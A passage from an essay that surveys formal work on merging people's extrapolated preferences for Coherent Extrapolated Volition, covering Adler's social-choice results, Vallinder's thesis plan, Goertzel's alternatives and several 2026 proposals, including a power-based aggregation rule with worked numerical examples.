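One of those seven works, Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), is about idealised people, although it doesn't mention CEV when setting out its problem. It starts from philosophical theories on which moral facts depend on what suitably improved advisors would prefer. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an action is right if it would win the approval of any observer who knew all the non-moral facts, could imagine anything, and was impartial, calm and consistent. Adler asks what is morally better when such advisors still disagree.

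His model gives each advisor a ranking that may leave some options uncompared, and the merged ranking may be incomplete too. He keeps the Pareto condition and Arrow's independence condition, and requires the rule to treat all advisors alike. Which rules remain depends on how far idealisation brings the advisors together:

| What idealisation guarantees | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| All advisors have the same ranking | The shared ranking |
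| Some disagreements are impossible | Several, including majority vote in some cases |
| Any disagreement is possible | Only the Unanimity Rule |

The Unanimity Rule avoids Arrow's impossibility result by leaving disputed pairs unranked. Adler shows that even in the middle case, two further conditions again leave the Unanimity Rule as the only possibility. One of them requires the moral ranking to depend only on the advisors' rankings.

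This is useful support for an AI that abstains where people's extrapolated wishes diverge. Yudkowsky proposed something like that informally, and Adler derives it from explicit conditions. But the conditions don't account for how strongly people feel, which Yudkowsky wanted to count. Adler discusses dropping some of these conditions. Adler also requires his advisors to be impartial. CEV doesn't require this of its participants, so Cederborg's fanatics could take part in it but might not qualify as Adler's advisors.

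Adler writes that philosophers had given the problem no sustained discussion, and that only a few social choice theorists had touched on it. This is better evidence that formal work on this step is rare than the 2025 claim is, because Adler is writing specifically about idealised preferences.

*Preferences*, a thesis plan by Vallinder, went further. He wrote it while studying philosophy and engineering mathematics at Lund University, and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded, put it on its website. The plan divides the problem into finding out what people want now, extrapolating to what they would want with full information, and merging the results, "especially in the context of machine superintelligence". The chapter on merging would have paid particular attention to distances between rankings and ended with a section on matching extrapolation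 methods to aggregation methods.

The idea behind that last section is good. Some ways of extrapolating people would leave them closer to agreement than others, so the best merging rule may depend on which extrapolation method the AI uses. Vallinder meant to ask whether any single rule would work with every method. Adler's results partly answer this question, since they link how much disagreement is left after idealisation to which rules remain. Vallinder's plan is an abstract and an outline, with no formulas or results.

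Adding the CEV proposals gives a short list:

| Work | Extrapolation | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's parliament | Assumed | Bargaining under a pretended lottery |
| AlexMennen's post | Assumed | Harsanyi's weighted sum |
| Adler | Assumed | Conditions that lead to unanimity |
| Ku's program | Specified for each brain | Distance between rankings |
| Vallinder | Planned | Planned |

Cederborg's filter modifies the first of these, and Christiano's single deliberator avoids merging. Goertzel's aggregated volition is not on the list because it rejects extrapolation. In a comment on his 2010 post *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he said that nobody had formalised CEV even as far as he had formalised his own idea, which was "not too far". His later work was less mathematical. According to the wiki page *Coherent Blended Volition*, he proposed in 2012 to blend different values creatively because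 readers had mistaken aggregation for averaging.

A more thorough search might find a few more entries, especially in economics, but the list would still be far shorter than the literature on ordinary preferences. Only Ku specifies both steps.

### Why there is so little

Yudkowsky himself advised against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI people build, because it is too complicated and indirect. Researchers who take his advice have more urgent problems to work on. This may explain the shortage of formal work among his readers, but not among the philosophers Adler had in mind, who were writing about ideal advisors long before CEV.

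The lack of data better explains the shortage of experiments. Lera-Leri and colleagues could test their model on European survey answers, but there is no survey of what Europeans would think after learning every relevant fact. Theorems and small simulations would not need such data, however. Goertzel suggested testing his proposal on simple artificial agents whose goals and beliefs are written out in logic. Researchers could do the same for CEV by giving the agents false beliefs, correcting those beliefs, and comparing how different rules merge the agents' values before and after the correction.

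Such a test would still require many choices. Goertzel listed six undecided settings in his own method, including how to average and how to weigh evidence, and suspected that CEV would have just as many if anyone wrote it down precisely. Slightly changing one weight might reverse the conclusion about whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie, so a formal version of CEV might not settle the arguments about it.

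The most important reason is probably that theorists saw no need for a separate subject. Anyone who assumes extrapolation is finished can borrow a rule from existing literature, as AlexMennen did with Harsanyi's. Borrowed rules work less well if people influence one another during extrapolation, or if the AI is unsure what some of them would want.

Several 2026 papers avoid the problem by choosing a different goal. They are too recent to explain the earlier shortage of formal work, but they may prolong it.

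*Position*, by Kazeev and Phan, rejects merged preferences because people often reward the wrong things. Users say they want honesty, for example, but give higher ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them. Kazeev and Phan instead propose competence as the objective, with accuracy, honesty and obedience to the law as limits on how an AI may pursue it. The AI may not lie to help a user stick to a treatment, however much good the lie might do. When no answer satisfies all the limits, the AI refuses.

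They describe these standards as what people want from AI on reflection. That is a claim about extrapolated wishes, but it rests on their own judgement, not on a procedure for consulting people. Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation moves moral decisions elsewhere rather than avoiding them, and a fixed set of standards at least makes some of those decisions openly, though not all. Kazeev and Phan accept that advice about education could aim at higher earnings, personal autonomy or social cohesion, and they let the user's goal decide. An AI that shapes one future for Ana, Ben and Chloe has three users with different goals, and the future each of them wants could meet the standards.

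*Positive Alignment* also changes the question. CEV was meant to specify what a single superintelligence should do with the future, while *Positive Alignment* is about helping people flourish now, in a world where many people and organisations build and use AI for their own purposes. That describes the present reasonably well, and it makes one merged objective less urgent. But if a single system ever gained the influence CEV assumed, we would again have to ask what it should do with the future.

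*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) has the AI merge measures of people's power instead of their values. For each person, the AI considers a wide range of possible goals rather than trying to learn the person's actual goals, which change and are hard to identify. It estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each goal, gives less credit for delays, and combines the estimates into a measure of power. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of 8 goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 units of power.

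They derive the rule for combining people's power from conditions much like those in social choice theory, including equal treatment and a preference for reducing inequality. With one of its settings at 1, the rule is

total = −log₂(2^(−Ana's power) + 2^(−Ben's power) + 2^(−Chloe's power)).

Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose among 8 goals and Chloe can choose between 2, which gives a total of 0.42. Doubling Chloe's choices raises the total to 1.00, while doubling Ana's raises it only to 0.54. Even unlimited power for Ana would raise it only to 0.68, so the AI has a strong incentive to help whoever has the least power.

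This prevents anyone from dominating the total with enormous utilities, because chances of success always lie between 0 and 1. Keeping people's options open also fits Yudkowsky's wish to avoid steering humanity into a narrow range of futures. But the AI counts goals that nobody has as much as goals that people care about deeply. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe all like future D less than B, yet the AI would choose D if it left them with slightly more power, even if they could never get back to B.
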